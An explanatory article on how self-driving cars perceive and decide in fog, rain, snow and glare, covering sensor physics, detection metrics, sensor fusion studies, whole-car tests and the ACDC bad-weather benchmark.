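# Self-driving cars in bad weather: the limits of learned perception and the weaker assurance of learned driving decisions

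## How a self-driving car sees, decides and moves

In a self-driving car, a computer does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking in response to what cameras and other sensors detect. Early versions date from the 1980s. Current ones rely on machine learning, in which engineers adjust a large mathematical function, called a neural network, on recorded examples until its output matches the right answers, rather than writing rules for recognising a cyclist, for instance. Some of these cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a former Google project, has passed 200 million driverless miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

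Bad weather makes driving harder for a self-driving car because rain, fog, snow and low sun interfere with its sensors, and wet or icy roads reduce its tyres' grip. Engineers disagree about how well learned systems cope with either problem, and about how to tell. The easiest way to understand how the car works is to follow it through a single event.

### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h down a wet city street when a woman standing at the kerb steps into the road 25 metres ahead. In a modular design, separate pieces of software work out how the car should respond, each passing its result to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the work into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

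Sensing is mostly hardware and conventional signal processing. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar uses reflected radio waves to measure both distance and speed. Waymo uses all three, partly because radar still works through heavy rain or fog that obscures a camera's view, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Later software can fill some gaps, for instance from a stored map, but it can't detect a pedestrian whom no sensor registered.

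Perception turns the sensor readings into a description of the road and the things on it, mostly using learned networks. Object detection finds each road user or obstacle, names its class and draws a box around it. Some detectors first propose regions that might contain something and then classify each region. Others do everything in a single pass, which is faster but somewhat less accurate. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the car can follow each road user and estimate their speed. Trackers can still be hand-written. The SORT method, which Kapse describes, uses a standard formula called the Kalman filter to predict each box's next position, then matches the predictions to the new boxes. All of this has to fit within the time allowed for producing a control signal. Kapse cites a limit of 90 milliseconds at 40 km/h, in which time the car travels about a metre.

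Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The simplest hand-written method assumes that each person or vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. This is quick to compute, but it predicts that a pedestrian standing at a kerb will stay there. A learned predictor can use the street layout and how people have moved in similar scenes, so it may assign some probability to the pedestrian stepping into the road before she starts to move.

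The planner decides what the car will do and sets its path and speed. In a hand-written planner, programmers specify traffic rules and a penalty for each undesirable thing, such as a collision risk, a harsh stop or a detour, and the software searches for the path and speed with the lowest total penalty. A learned planner learns its behaviour from data, often through imitation learning, in which engineers train it to copy recorded human driving. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, where the planner tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good ones. For the woman in the road, the options are to brake hard, brake gently or steer round her, and the right choice depends on the traffic alongside and how much grip the road has.

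Motion control turns the planned path into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers usually write this part by hand, from equations for how the vehicle responds, although a network can learn it too. Rain lengthens the braking distance. With round figures for tyre friction (0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.4 on wet), a car at 40 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop in the dry and about 16 in the wet. If the brakes engage half a second after the woman steps out, the car travels 5.5 metres before braking and stops on the wet road after 21 metres, nearly 4 metres short of her. If drops on the lens delay detection, so that the brakes engage after a full second, the car needs 27 metres and hits her. On a dry road, it would have stopped in 20 metres with the same delay.

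### One network in place of five steps

The modular design lets engineers debug each component on its own and replace one without rebuilding the rest, advantages that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) also lists. Its weakness is that errors pass from one component to the next. If perception misreads a traffic light, the planner works from the wrong colour. Each hand-over also loses information. For example, a detector that passes on only a box and the label "pedestrian" leaves out that the woman is looking at her phone.

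A strictly end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. ALVINN, a 1989 research vehicle, used a network with 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building much larger systems on the same principle, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that his company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar. Waymo was assessing its own trials, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the firm with the longest head start.

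The contrast between end-to-end and modular systems is less sharp than the marketing suggests. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many systems called end-to-end keep structured intermediate descriptions of the scene. They count as end-to-end because engineers train the parts together, towards the final driving behaviour. By that definition, Waymo's car qualifies too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a list of objects, alongside a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) for unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate layer then checks each trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving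 systems are more similar than people think* argues that the rival designs are converging, and points to a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly monolithic network.

A self-driving car's design affects what a safety assessor can inspect. If the car produces a list of objects, an engineer can check whether a pedestrian is on it. If a single network turns pixels directly into driving commands and the car fails to brake, the network may have missed the pedestrian or detected her and responded badly, and the commands alone won't show which.

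### Scoring perception

Boxes suit people and cars but not the road surface, so engineers use semantic segmentation for the road. It gives every pixel or laser point a class such as road, pavement or person.

Scores for both tasks are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the woman's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A common pass mark is 0.5, so this counts as a correct detection. If the box is 20 pixels off instead, the IoU drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. That counts as two errors, a false detection and a missed pedestrian, even though a car that braked for the misplaced box would probably not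 have hit her.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a wet street holds ten pedestrians and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. Each box has a confidence value, and engineers set the minimum confidence for accepting a box. If they lower it, the detector might draw twelve boxes, eight of them correct. Recall then rises to 0.8 and precision falls to 0.67, so the car finds more of the pedestrians but also brakes more often for pedestrians who aren't there.

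Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes that trade-off in one number. For each class, the scoring program lowers the confidence threshold, calculates the precision at each level of recall and averages the results. It then takes the mean over all classes. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the program divides the number of pixels where prediction and truth agree on that class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages over the classes. Both scores run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as percentages.

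Neither measures danger. Suppose that nine classes in a ten-class test score 0.85 and "person" scores 0.35. The mIoU is still 0.80. The score for a single class can also hide a missed object. A nearby pedestrian may fill 5,000 pixels and a distant one 200, so a network that labels the near one perfectly and misses the far one completely scores 5,000 / 5,200, or 0.96, for "person". Recall doesn't reflect when misses occur. A detector that finds a pedestrian in 990 frames out of 1,000 has a recall of 0.99. The tracker can bridge ten isolated misses, but if they come in a row on a camera that takes ten frames a second, the pedestrian goes undetected for a whole second, while a car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres. Guan and colleagues make the general point that detection scores may be only weakly related to good planning.

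A single score also doesn't show how performance falls as the weather gets worse. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) instead added artificial fog, rain, snow or difficult light to an image at increasing strength and recorded the strength at which the detector first failed. Over seven conditions, Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector from 2015, averaged 71.9% on this scale, against about 43% for two faster single-pass detectors from the YOLO family. They acknowledge doubts about whether digital rain or fog reproduces the effect of real rain or fog on a sensor.

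### Conditions outside the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If most of the training images show dry streets, few will show a woman under an umbrella, seen through a smeared lens, with headlights reflecting off the wet road. The network's error rate on dry test images then gives little guidance to its error rate on images like that.

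Learned planners are exposed to the same kind of shift, and their own mistakes can add to it. Recordings of competent human driving mostly show the car in the middle of its lane at a sensible distance from everything else. If a planner trained on them makes a small mistake and drifts towards the kerb, the car is in a position that the recordings rarely contain, and the planner's next output is likely to be worse. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. ChauffeurNet, an imitation-learning planner, was trained on data with added artificial disturbances so that it also had examples of recovery. Compounding is one reason to prefer closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what it meets next, to open-loop tests, which compare its output with a recording.

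### Where the car may drive, and who is responsible

Developers can limit the exposure by restricting where and when the car drives. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions developers designed it for, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. The domain that Waymo (2026) gave California regulators in August includes all rain and fog but, for now, excludes driverless operation where snow or ice is widespread on the ground. A California Department of Motor Vehicles permit list from 2025 or earlier shows tighter limits for other companies. It listed Zoox for light rain and fog at up to 45 mph in San Francisco, and WeRide for daytime driving in nothing worse than light inclement weather.

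An entry such as "all rain" records what a company intends and a regulator accepts, not how well the car has been measured to drive in heavy rain. Weather limits also depend on degradation detection, a system's ability to detect when its sensing is too poor to rely on. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software fails to do this adequately in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

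That warning matters because the Tesla system still needs a driver. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the standard scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the levels. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 system with both, while the human stays fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere in any conditions. Levels 1 and 2 count as driver assistance, while "driverless" means that nobody at the wheel is responsible for the driving. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, and it describes the role that the designers intended. Under ISO/SAE's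 *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. As of April 2026, consumer cars offer only driver assistance and partial automation (Levels 1 and 2), according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, an overview page from the NTSB, which investigates crashes in the US.

### Performing well and proving it

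Arguments about self-driving cars often confuse three questions: how well a component works, how well the whole car drives, and how well anyone has shown either to be safe. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A car with a mediocre detector can still be safe if it slows down in rain, which gives it more time to detect a pedestrian, or if its radar picks up what the camera missed. An excellent detector doesn't make a car safe if the planner swerves around the pedestrian into oncoming traffic. And a car may be safe even though its maker can't demonstrate it, because the car has driven too few miles overall or too few in snow.

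Waymo stated in its 2025 account that its cars have achieved a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This company figure covers the whole car and pools the conditions in which the fleet drove. It is weak evidence about perception in fog, because the overall rate could stay excellent even if the cars did badly on a few foggy miles.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can examine, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Global rules that a UN vehicle standards forum adopted in June 2026 require both performance and assurance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must demonstrate through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk.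 *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article on the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, calls the underlying method a "safety case", a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

Two claims about learned driving systems in bad weather are in dispute, and they are of different kinds. The first, that learned perception is still less reliable than a human driver in fog, rain, snow and glare, is about the performance of one component. It would be false if the machines missed fewer hazards than people do in the same conditions. The comparison is hard to make because human drivers aren't scored by mean average precision (mAP), as detection models are, and because, as Pettersen and Zhu note, people and detection models fail in different ways.

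The other claim, about assurance, is that developers are even further from showing that learned decision-making and motion control (here including planning) are safe than they are for perception. To refute it, they would need evidence about learned planners that outsiders can examine and that is at least as strong as their evidence for perception. Neither a low crash rate alone nor a single bad manoeuvre would settle the question.

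## What fog, rain and snow do to cameras, lidar and radar

Fog, rain and snow affect cameras, lidar and radar differently, which is the main reason for fitting a car with more than one kind of sensor. Until about 2019, engineers had little data for testing how well this works in bad weather, because most public driving recordings were made in fair weather. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large set of bad-weather recordings from several types of sensor at once. The paper's detectors are now old, but the physics of how weather affects each sensor hasn't changed.

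### Ten thousand kilometres of northern winter

The team, from Mercedes-Benz, Ulm University, Princeton and the imaging firm Algolux, drove a test car 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The car carried a pair of colour cameras, two roof-mounted lidars with ranges of 100 and 120 metres, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera. The gated camera fires a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns, which keeps most of the light scattered by nearby fog out of the image.

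The sensors recorded 1.4 million frames, and the team labelled every hundredth. The labelled set has about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below 1 km) and 1,000 in dense fog (below 100 metres). Dense fog is hard to record even when people go looking for it. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog is present during only 0.01% of typical driving in North America.

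They therefore also used a fog chamber, where they could set the visibility to 30, 40 or 50 metres, with day or night lighting. They recorded 35,000 frames there and labelled 1,500 of them. When visibility was below 50 metres, the lidar's range fell to 25 metres or less, while the radar signal barely changed.

### Why fog hides a pedestrian

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Some of the light from an object never reaches the camera, and some daylight that has nothing to do with the object gets scattered into the lens. The standard haze equation describes both effects:

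I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that arrives unscattered. It falls with the distance d at a rate set by β, which is larger for thicker fog.

Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which an object keeps 2% of its contrast. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02, V = 3.912/β. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.039 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.956), or about 14%, of its contrast.

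Suppose a woman in a dark coat is standing on a foggy road, 50 metres from a camera. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, her coat measures 40 in clear air, the road beside her 140 and the fog 200. Through the fog, the camera records 178 for the coat and 192 for the road, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 14. Software can restore the contrast by amplifying it sevenfold, but this amplifies the camera's noise equally. A network trained on clear images may also fail to recognise the woman in the washed-out image, even though the information is still there.

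The equation assumes that the fog and daylight are uniform. At night, much of the scattered light comes from the car's own headlights, which is why full beam makes it harder to see in fog.

### Laser pulses and false echoes

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. If fog weakens infrared light about as much as visible light, a pulse sent to an object 50 metres away in the same fog comes back with 14% of 14%, or 2%, of the strength it would have had in clear air. The same calculation gives 2% for an object at 25 metres when visibility is 50 metres, which is about the limit of the lidars' range in the chamber. As a rough rule, lidars of that generation worked up to a distance of half the visibility.

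That distance limits the car's speed. The car in the earlier wet-road example stops from 40 km/h in 21 metres, just inside a 25-metre lidar range. From 60 km/h it would need 44 metres.

Droplets also reflect some of the pulse straight back, and the lidar may register that echo as an object. Valentina Donzella of the University of Warwick, whose group tested lidar in simulated rain, says in *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022) that as rain gets heavier, the lidar's range decreases and false returns multiply. In the same article, a vice-president of the lidar maker Ouster says that water doesn't obscure the lidar signal. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and the fog results, at least, are evidence against it.

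Rain interferes with lidar less than fog does, because the same amount of water blocks much less light as a few large drops than as many small ones. Engineers can reduce false echoes. The lidars on the Bijelic car could record two echoes per pulse, the strongest and the last, so a snowflake's echo didn't have to hide the car behind it. Filters can also delete isolated points, since a snowflake usually produces one point and a car produces many. But a thin or distant object may also produce only a few points, so a filter could delete it too.

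Researchers at Örebro University compared such filters in *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025). The filters removed only part of the noise, and each needed tuning for the particular lidar, task and type of weather. Bad weather made object detection worse, and filtering partly restored it. The researchers also tested localization, in which the car works out its position by matching lidar points to a stored map. Localization still worked in heavy snowfall with a map made in clear weather, but failed in dense fog because the lidar detected too few recognisable features.

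### Dirty sensors and low sun

Water, ice and slush on the sensor itself can be worse than weather in the air between the sensor and the object. A drop on a lens blurs a whole patch of the scene and stays there from frame to frame. In *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?*, a talk on the EU-funded ROADVIEW project, Aksoy presents two sets of readings taken 8.5 seconds apart while wet, sticky snow built up on a moving car. In that time the lidar and camera degraded badly, and the radar degraded more gradually. At 40 km/h a car covers 94 metres in 8.5 seconds. This is one recorded episode, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a car can't rely on a sensor check made at the start of a trip.

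The wipers can clear the view of a camera behind the windscreen. Phil Magney, whose firm VSI Labs tests automated vehicles, points out in Grant's article that lidars and thermal cameras don't work behind UV-protected glass, so they sit outside and need their own cleaning systems. Under ROADVIEW's approach, the car continuously estimates visibility and slipperiness, and stops at the roadside if either goes beyond its limits.

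Low sun mostly affects cameras. Each pixel can register only so much light, and once it reaches that limit, a pedestrian in front of the sun and the sky around her look equally white. Dirt or water on the glass spreads the light over more of the image, and a wet road reflects sunlight into the camera from below. Lidar is less affected because it supplies its own light and filters out nearly every other wavelength, and radar uses radio waves instead of light.

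### Why radar gets through

Automotive radar usually works at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, so small compared with the radar wave that they hardly disturb it. They scatter light strongly because they are large compared with its wavelength. Raindrops are a millimetre or more across, so heavy rain weakens radar somewhat.

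Radar's long wavelength also makes its detail coarse. The smallest angle an antenna can distinguish is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. A resolution of 1 degree needs an effective width of about 22 centimetres. The antenna would have to be more than a metre wide to match a good lidar's 0.18 degrees.

*K-Radar* (2022), a set of bad-weather recordings, lists those two resolutions for its sensors. Its "4D" radar measures height and speed as well as distance and direction. At 50 metres, the radar's 1 degree spans 87 centimetres and the lidar's 0.18 degrees spans 16. About three columns of laser points fall on a person half a metre wide, while a single radar cell covers the person and part of whatever is next to them. Radar's speed readings help separate a moving car from a parked one, but they cover only speed towards or away from the sensor, and a pedestrian crossing the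 road has little speed in that direction.

### What the detectors made of the recordings

Bijelic and colleagues trained the same type of detector on each sensor separately and on several combinations, using only clear-weather frames. They then tested the detectors in both clear and bad weather. The scores below are average precision for cars, from 0 to 100, in the easiest of three difficulty categories.

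| Input to the detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| Gated camera | 77.1 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| Lidar | 73.5 | 68.4 | 29.0 | 67.5 |
| Radar | 10.3 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| All four, joined just before the output | 87.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 85.5 |
| All four, weighted by information content | 89.8 | 90.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 |

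The lidar result is what the physics predicts. The camera result is more surprising, because the camera scored slightly higher in dense fog than in clear weather. Fog can't have improved the images. Bijelic and colleagues explain that the foggy scenes had fewer cars and larger gaps between them, so fewer cars were partly hidden. The camera may well have lost some performance to the fog and gained it back from easier scenes, but we can't separate the two effects from the table.

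The test also suited cameras, because the detectors had to draw boxes in the camera's image and got no credit for measuring distance, which lidar and radar do best. Radar scored very low because its resolution is coarse and it could report only 100 targets. The scores cover only cars. Pedestrians are smaller and would be lost in the noise sooner.

### Combining the sensors, and how that fails

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. In the simplest case, it helps because the sensors fail at different times. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of objects, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same object only 0.25% of the time.

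Two sensors' misses are not independent overall if the same weather degrades both. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of objects, and all the misses happen in the foggy tenth of the driving, where each sensor misses half of the objects. Even if the misses are independent within the fog, both sensors miss a quarter of the objects there, or 2.5% of the total. That is ten times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent across all driving. A second sensor helps more when the weather that disables the first doesn't also disable it, so in fog a radar complements a camera better than a lidar does.

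The fifth row of the table shows a different kind of failure. In clear weather, the detector that combined all four sensors beat the camera alone. In dense fog it scored 74.1, nearly 14 points below the camera alone, although it received the same camera images. It had learned from clear-weather data that an object in the camera image also appears in the lidar data. In fog the lidar returned clutter or nothing, which kept the detector from making good use of the camera images.

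More foggy training data would help, but very little exists. Bijelic and colleagues instead had their network weight each region of each sensor's data by its entropy, a measure of how varied the values are. A patch that fog has turned uniformly grey has low entropy, so the network can give it less weight. They also switched off sensors at random during training. The detector performed well in dense fog without having trained on any, but it did no better there than the camera alone on the easy cases, and only 2 to 3 points better on the harder ones. Entropy is also an imperfect guide, because a patch full of snow clutter has high entropy.

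Later researchers have tried to train networks more directly to choose which sensor to rely on. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) convert camera, lidar and 4D radar data into a common format. The network can then compare the sensors patch by patch and give more weight to whichever is usable. They trained it on all seven combinations of the three sensors. On the K-Radar recordings, it scored 73.6 for placing three-dimensional boxes around cars, about 20 points above the best earlier method.

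Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to detectors that already combined lidar and radar. The camera helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little and sometimes made the result worse. They then trained the network to estimate how reliable the camera was in each part of the image, based on whether its data agreed with the lidar and radar data at the same spot. When unreliable regions were reduced to as little as a fifth of their normal strength, adding the camera improved the score for three-dimensional boxes by up to 7.4 points.

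The camera did much worse in these experiments than in 2019. One likely reason is that its lens was often obstructed, since a clean lens gives a better image in fog than a lens covered in slush. Park and colleagues sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by the state of the camera image and found 21 clean, 28 partly obscured and 9 in which rain, snow or fog completely blocked the view.

These improvements are real but cover a narrow range. Both groups work at KAIST, a South Korean university. Their main comparisons count only cars in a strip 72 metres long and less than 13 metres wide, and a pedestrian waiting on the far pavement could easily be outside it.

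### The argument for cameras alone

Some engineers would instead leave out the extra sensors, as Tesla did when it removed radar from its cars. They argue that different sensors give conflicting readings. If the radar detects something solid ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them. The car may brake hard for an overhead sign if the software relies on the radar, and the radar adds nothing if the software relies on the camera. They argue that a single type of sensor avoids these conflicts, costs less and lets the developer put all its effort into one kind of data, and that people also drive mainly by sight.

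The 2019 results give this argument some support. Adding sensors made detection worse in dense fog, and the more careful method barely improved on the camera. An engineer who had only the simpler fusion methods of the time could reasonably have preferred the camera alone.

But removing a sensor doesn't correct the remaining sensors' errors, and it makes them harder to detect. If glare hides a truck from the only type of sensor on the car, the software has no other reading to check the empty image against. When sensors disagree, at least one must be wrong, and Park and colleagues used such disagreement to find the bad parts of an image. In their experiments, the camera was the sensor that made the results worse, but nobody proposes to drive without one, since lidar and radar can't read a traffic light. The better lesson from both sets of results is that fusion has to allow for sensors that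 fail, and that a car that needs to drive in fog should have at least one sensor that works in it. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes radar as the sensor that poor visibility affects least.

### Tests on whole cars

Detection scores don't measure whether a car would have stopped. For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American motoring organisation AAA tested the driver assistance systems in four 2020-model crossovers. A nozzle sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen in front of the camera, with the wipers running. The road stayed dry and the radar wasn't sprayed, so the test isolated the effect of water on the glass.

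At 45 mph (72 km/h), the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs with the spray on. The Volkswagen left the lane every time. In the braking test, each car approached a stationary dummy car while the driver did nothing. AAA reported collisions in 17% of the sprayed runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph.

The run-by-run results are less dramatic. The Toyota accounted for five of the six collisions with the spray on, and the Hyundai had none. In the 35 mph runs, the Buick hit the dummy once with the spray on and twice without it, and both dry impacts were at under 5 mph. Overall, 17% of the dry runs at 35 mph also ended in a collision, so the spray added two collisions in twelve runs. AAA left the Volkswagen out of the braking results after learning that it braked by radar alone, so water on the windscreen couldn't have affected it.

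So the test is good evidence that water on the glass could make some camera-based systems of that period fail, but only weak evidence of how often this happened. It may understate the effect of real rain, which also wets the road. Grant adds that none of the cars warned the driver that its performance had dropped.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, began to score this kind of robustness in 2026. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes the scoring. About 80% of the score for avoiding frontal and lane-departure collisions comes from standard tests, 10% from harder versions of them and 10% from "robustness layers". These layers are variations such as a pedestrian in dark clothing, roadside clutter, low sun or bad weather.

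However, Euro NCAP runs no track test for rain, fog, dirt or ice. The manufacturer submits its own road-driving data to show that the function remains available, and some loss of performance is acceptable. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the instructions for test laboratories, covers parked bicycles, bollards and the headlamps of an oncoming car, but includes no set-up for rain or fog. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is not fully independent on these points. They call the arrangement transitional and accept that a car with little robustness can still earn a moderate to good rating. A 2026 star rating therefore doesn't measure how well a car brakes in fog.

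*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a 2026 conference paper by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, measures how some of the new conditions affect sensors. They fitted one production camera and one production radar to a saloon car, drove it at dummy cars on a test track and compared each reading with satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres. At night the camera detected the target much less often and misjudged its distance and speed more, while the radar was almost unaffected. They conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying better sensors. But they didn't test rain or fog, and they expect weather to affect perception significantly, so their conclusion doesn't extend to bad weather.

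In exploratory tests on four cars, Palao and colleagues found that changes meant to challenge decision and control, such as a target moving at a slightly different speed or angle, generally reduced performance more often than changes meant to challenge perception. They caution that it is too early to rank the two. One reason for caution is Perez and colleagues' finding that turning the target car to a different angle, which Euro NCAP counts as a test of decision and control, also made the camera's distance readings worse.

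## Detection and segmentation on the ACDC bad-weather benchmark

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, is a collection of photographs of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Researchers use it to test how well camera-only networks find road users and label the scene. In *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues describe 4,006 photographs, about a thousand per condition, each paired with a view of the same place on a clear day. An extended version of the paper, published in 2026, adds newer networks and labels for 1,503 of the clear views.

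The team filmed with a GoPro action camera, mostly in towns and cities. They drove every route again in clear weather and matched the frames by GPS position. They kept only stretches where the fog, rain or snow was intense. Each recording contains a single condition, so ACDC has no rain at night. It also has no category for glare. The training and test photographs come from different places, so a network can't score well by memorising a street.

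### What the annotators couldn't make out

Annotators labelled each pixel with one of 19 classes, such as road, pavement, person or bus, in two stages. In the first, they worked from the bad-weather photograph alone and left blank any pixel they couldn't assign with certainty. In the second, they used the clear view and the video around the frame to fill gaps and correct mistakes. In one snowy photograph, a patch at the lower right was unidentifiable until the clear view showed that it was road. Annotation took an average of 3.3 hours per photograph.

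About 15% of the pixels had no label after the first stage. The second stage labeled half of those, and the scoring excludes the rest.

Annotators with plenty of time couldn't confidently label 15% of the image area. We can't treat this as a human score to compare with a network's, because the annotators were told to leave a pixel blank when in doubt. They also studied still images, whereas a driver sees a moving scene and has less than a second. Sakaridis and colleagues don't report how a person would have scored on the final labels.

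The clear view also helps only with stationary things, such as kerbs. A pedestrian who was crossing in the fog has gone by the time the car comes back, so for moving road users the annotators had only the video. A person too faint to make out in any frame has no label, and a detector is not penalised for missing them. The test therefore probably omits some of the cases that matter most for safety.

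Sakaridis and colleagues use the unclear regions in a second task. The network has to output a confidence for each pixel as well as a class, and it scores better if its confidence is low where the annotators needed help. DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, scored 67.8 with its own confidence values. Replacing those values with the annotators' map of unclear regions raised the score to 73.3. The network's own confidence values were evidently only a partial guide to which parts of the image it couldn't classify reliably.

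### Separating the weather from the camera

A network trained on one set of recordings usually does worse on another, even in good weather, because the camera and the streets are different. ACDC's clear views allow a rough correction for this because they share the camera and roads of its bad-weather and night photographs. Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of fair-weather photographs from mostly German cities, on both halves of ACDC. DeepLabv2, an older network, scored a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 51.7 on the clear views and 38.0 on the bad-weather and night photographs. A newer network based on SegFormer scored 68.4 and 56.8. Bad conditions therefore lowered the scores by 12 to 14 points.

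In object detection, Faster R-CNN, also trained on Cityscapes, averaged 25.9 on the clear views and 20.8 in bad conditions. But its score for cars was higher in bad conditions (51.9 against 45.4), and its scores for people and buses hardly changed. The average fell because scores dropped for riders, motorcycles, bicycles and trains. Bad weather is unlikely to make cars easier to detect, so the two halves of ACDC probably contain different traffic. The same problem comes up in the newer studies.

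### Five detectors trained on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime photographs from BDD100K, a set of American driving recordings, and on no bad-weather images. The detectors were three YOLO models (YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLO11m), Faster R-CNN, and DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The researchers scored each detector on four classes of object, using another 3,563 BDD100K photographs for clear weather and ACDC for bad weather.

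Each loss is a percentage of the clear-weather score. YOLO11m's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.682 in clear weather to 0.517 in rain, a loss of 0.165 / 0.682, or 24%. If a detector did better in bad weather, its loss was recorded as zero. The table gives YOLO11m's losses, with the number of labelled objects in brackets.

| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% (2,134) | 6% (7,197) | 0% (2,371) | 22% (2,000) |
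| Person | 10% (238) | 24% (1,826) | 10% (778) | 35% (829) |
| Truck | 0% (401) | 21% (553) | 38% (173) | 91% (22) |
| Bus | 0% (23) | 52% (200) | 58% (68) | 78% (57) |
| Average score | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |

Buses and trucks have a large influence on how the bottom row ranks the weather conditions. The average gives each class equal weight, so 57 buses and 22 trucks account for half of the night score and 2,000 cars for a quarter. If we average only cars and people, the losses are about 5% in fog, 14% in rain, 4% in snow and 27% at night. Night is still clearly the worst, but its loss is half as large, and snow is no longer as bad as rain.

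The zero for fog is also misleading. YOLO11m's average rose slightly in fog because its score for buses went up by 11%, and there were only 23 buses. Meanwhile, its score for people fell by 10%.

Mahin and colleagues suggest that detecting buses depends more on good light and contrast than detecting cars does, which may be part of the explanation. But their clear-weather buses were American and their bad-weather buses were Swiss, filmed with a different camera. A detector trained on American buses could do worse on Swiss ones in any weather. The earlier Faster R-CNN result supports this explanation, since the detector scored 19.4 for buses on ACDC's clear views and 19.6 in bad conditions. Testing their own detectors on the clear views too would have removed much of the doubt.

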